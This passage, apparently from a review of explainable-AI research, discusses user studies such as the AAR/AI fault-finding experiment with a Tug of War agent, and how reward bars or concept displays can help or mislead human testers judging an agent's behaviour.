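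In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the guidance on 65 people who had played strategy games but had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a game of Tug of War and looked for faults in its reasoning at two decisions, which contained ten known faults. The researchers had found these faults in the agent's predictions and exaggerated the ones that were hard to see. In one fault, the agent predicted two new units from a building that could produce only one.

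Both groups saw the same explanation, a search tree showing the moves the agent considered, the opponent's likely replies and the resulting situations. One group explored it freely. The other followed the review process, which required them to say what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They also had to finish examining one line of the tree before starting another.

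| Average per person | Free exploration | After-Action Review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten known faults found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 12% | 18% |

The higher share of matching reports suggests that the guided group wasn't just guessing more often. However, the experiment tested the process and not the explanation. Both groups saw the tree's bars for named outcomes, such as the destruction of a particular base, so the results can't show whether those bars helped. The study also didn't include concept units that a designer had trained to match a name.

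The study is still relevant to the developers' case studies because it counted the faults that people missed. Even with guidance and a detailed explanation, participants missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Developers would probably find more than these participants did, but a handful of published successes can't show how many more. The same process could easily be combined with reward bars. People could predict the agent's move, inspect each bar and explain any value that looked wrong. This might have led more of them to notice the inflated penalties for harming allies.

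### Why a helpful concept may still mislead

These experiments measure how much a display helps people, but they can't show whether the network uses the displayed values. A crash gauge could help a tester predict nearly every swerve even if it were only a side output.

The reverse also happens. The reward bars described the agent's decision correctly, because the penalties for harming allies were part of the sum that determined its choices. But the bars were wrong as forecasts of what the finished agent would do to its allies. Someone who read them as forecasts might have kept the agent away from friendly units for fear of attacks it was very unlikely to make.

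The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the car relies on the supposed crash gauge that actually detects rain. Every obstacle in the test drives appears in the rain, so testers who see the gauge predict the car's behaviour better than testers who don't. They conclude that the car recognises obstacles and approve it for dry roads, where the gauge stays low and the car fails to avoid obstacles. Testers who hadn't seen the gauge might have asked for more tests before approving the car.

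Wrong values can also make people reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked at photographs the network had classified correctly. People who could see the concepts but not change them seemed less likely to accept the right answer when more concepts were wrong. People who could change them showed no such pattern. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

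People's ratings are unlikely to reveal these problems. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers without a matching rise in their confidence or satisfaction. In the Blackjack study, players who saw only recommendations from an accurate network rated the quality of the network's explanations at 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that saw concepts.

None of these studies included a group that saw false explanations, such as reward bars with two of the names swapped. Adding one would make the experiments stronger. If this group predicted the agent's behavior as well as people who saw the correct names, the benefit would not depend on what the names mean. If they did worse but felt just as confident, the experiment would show how easily a plausible name can mislead people.
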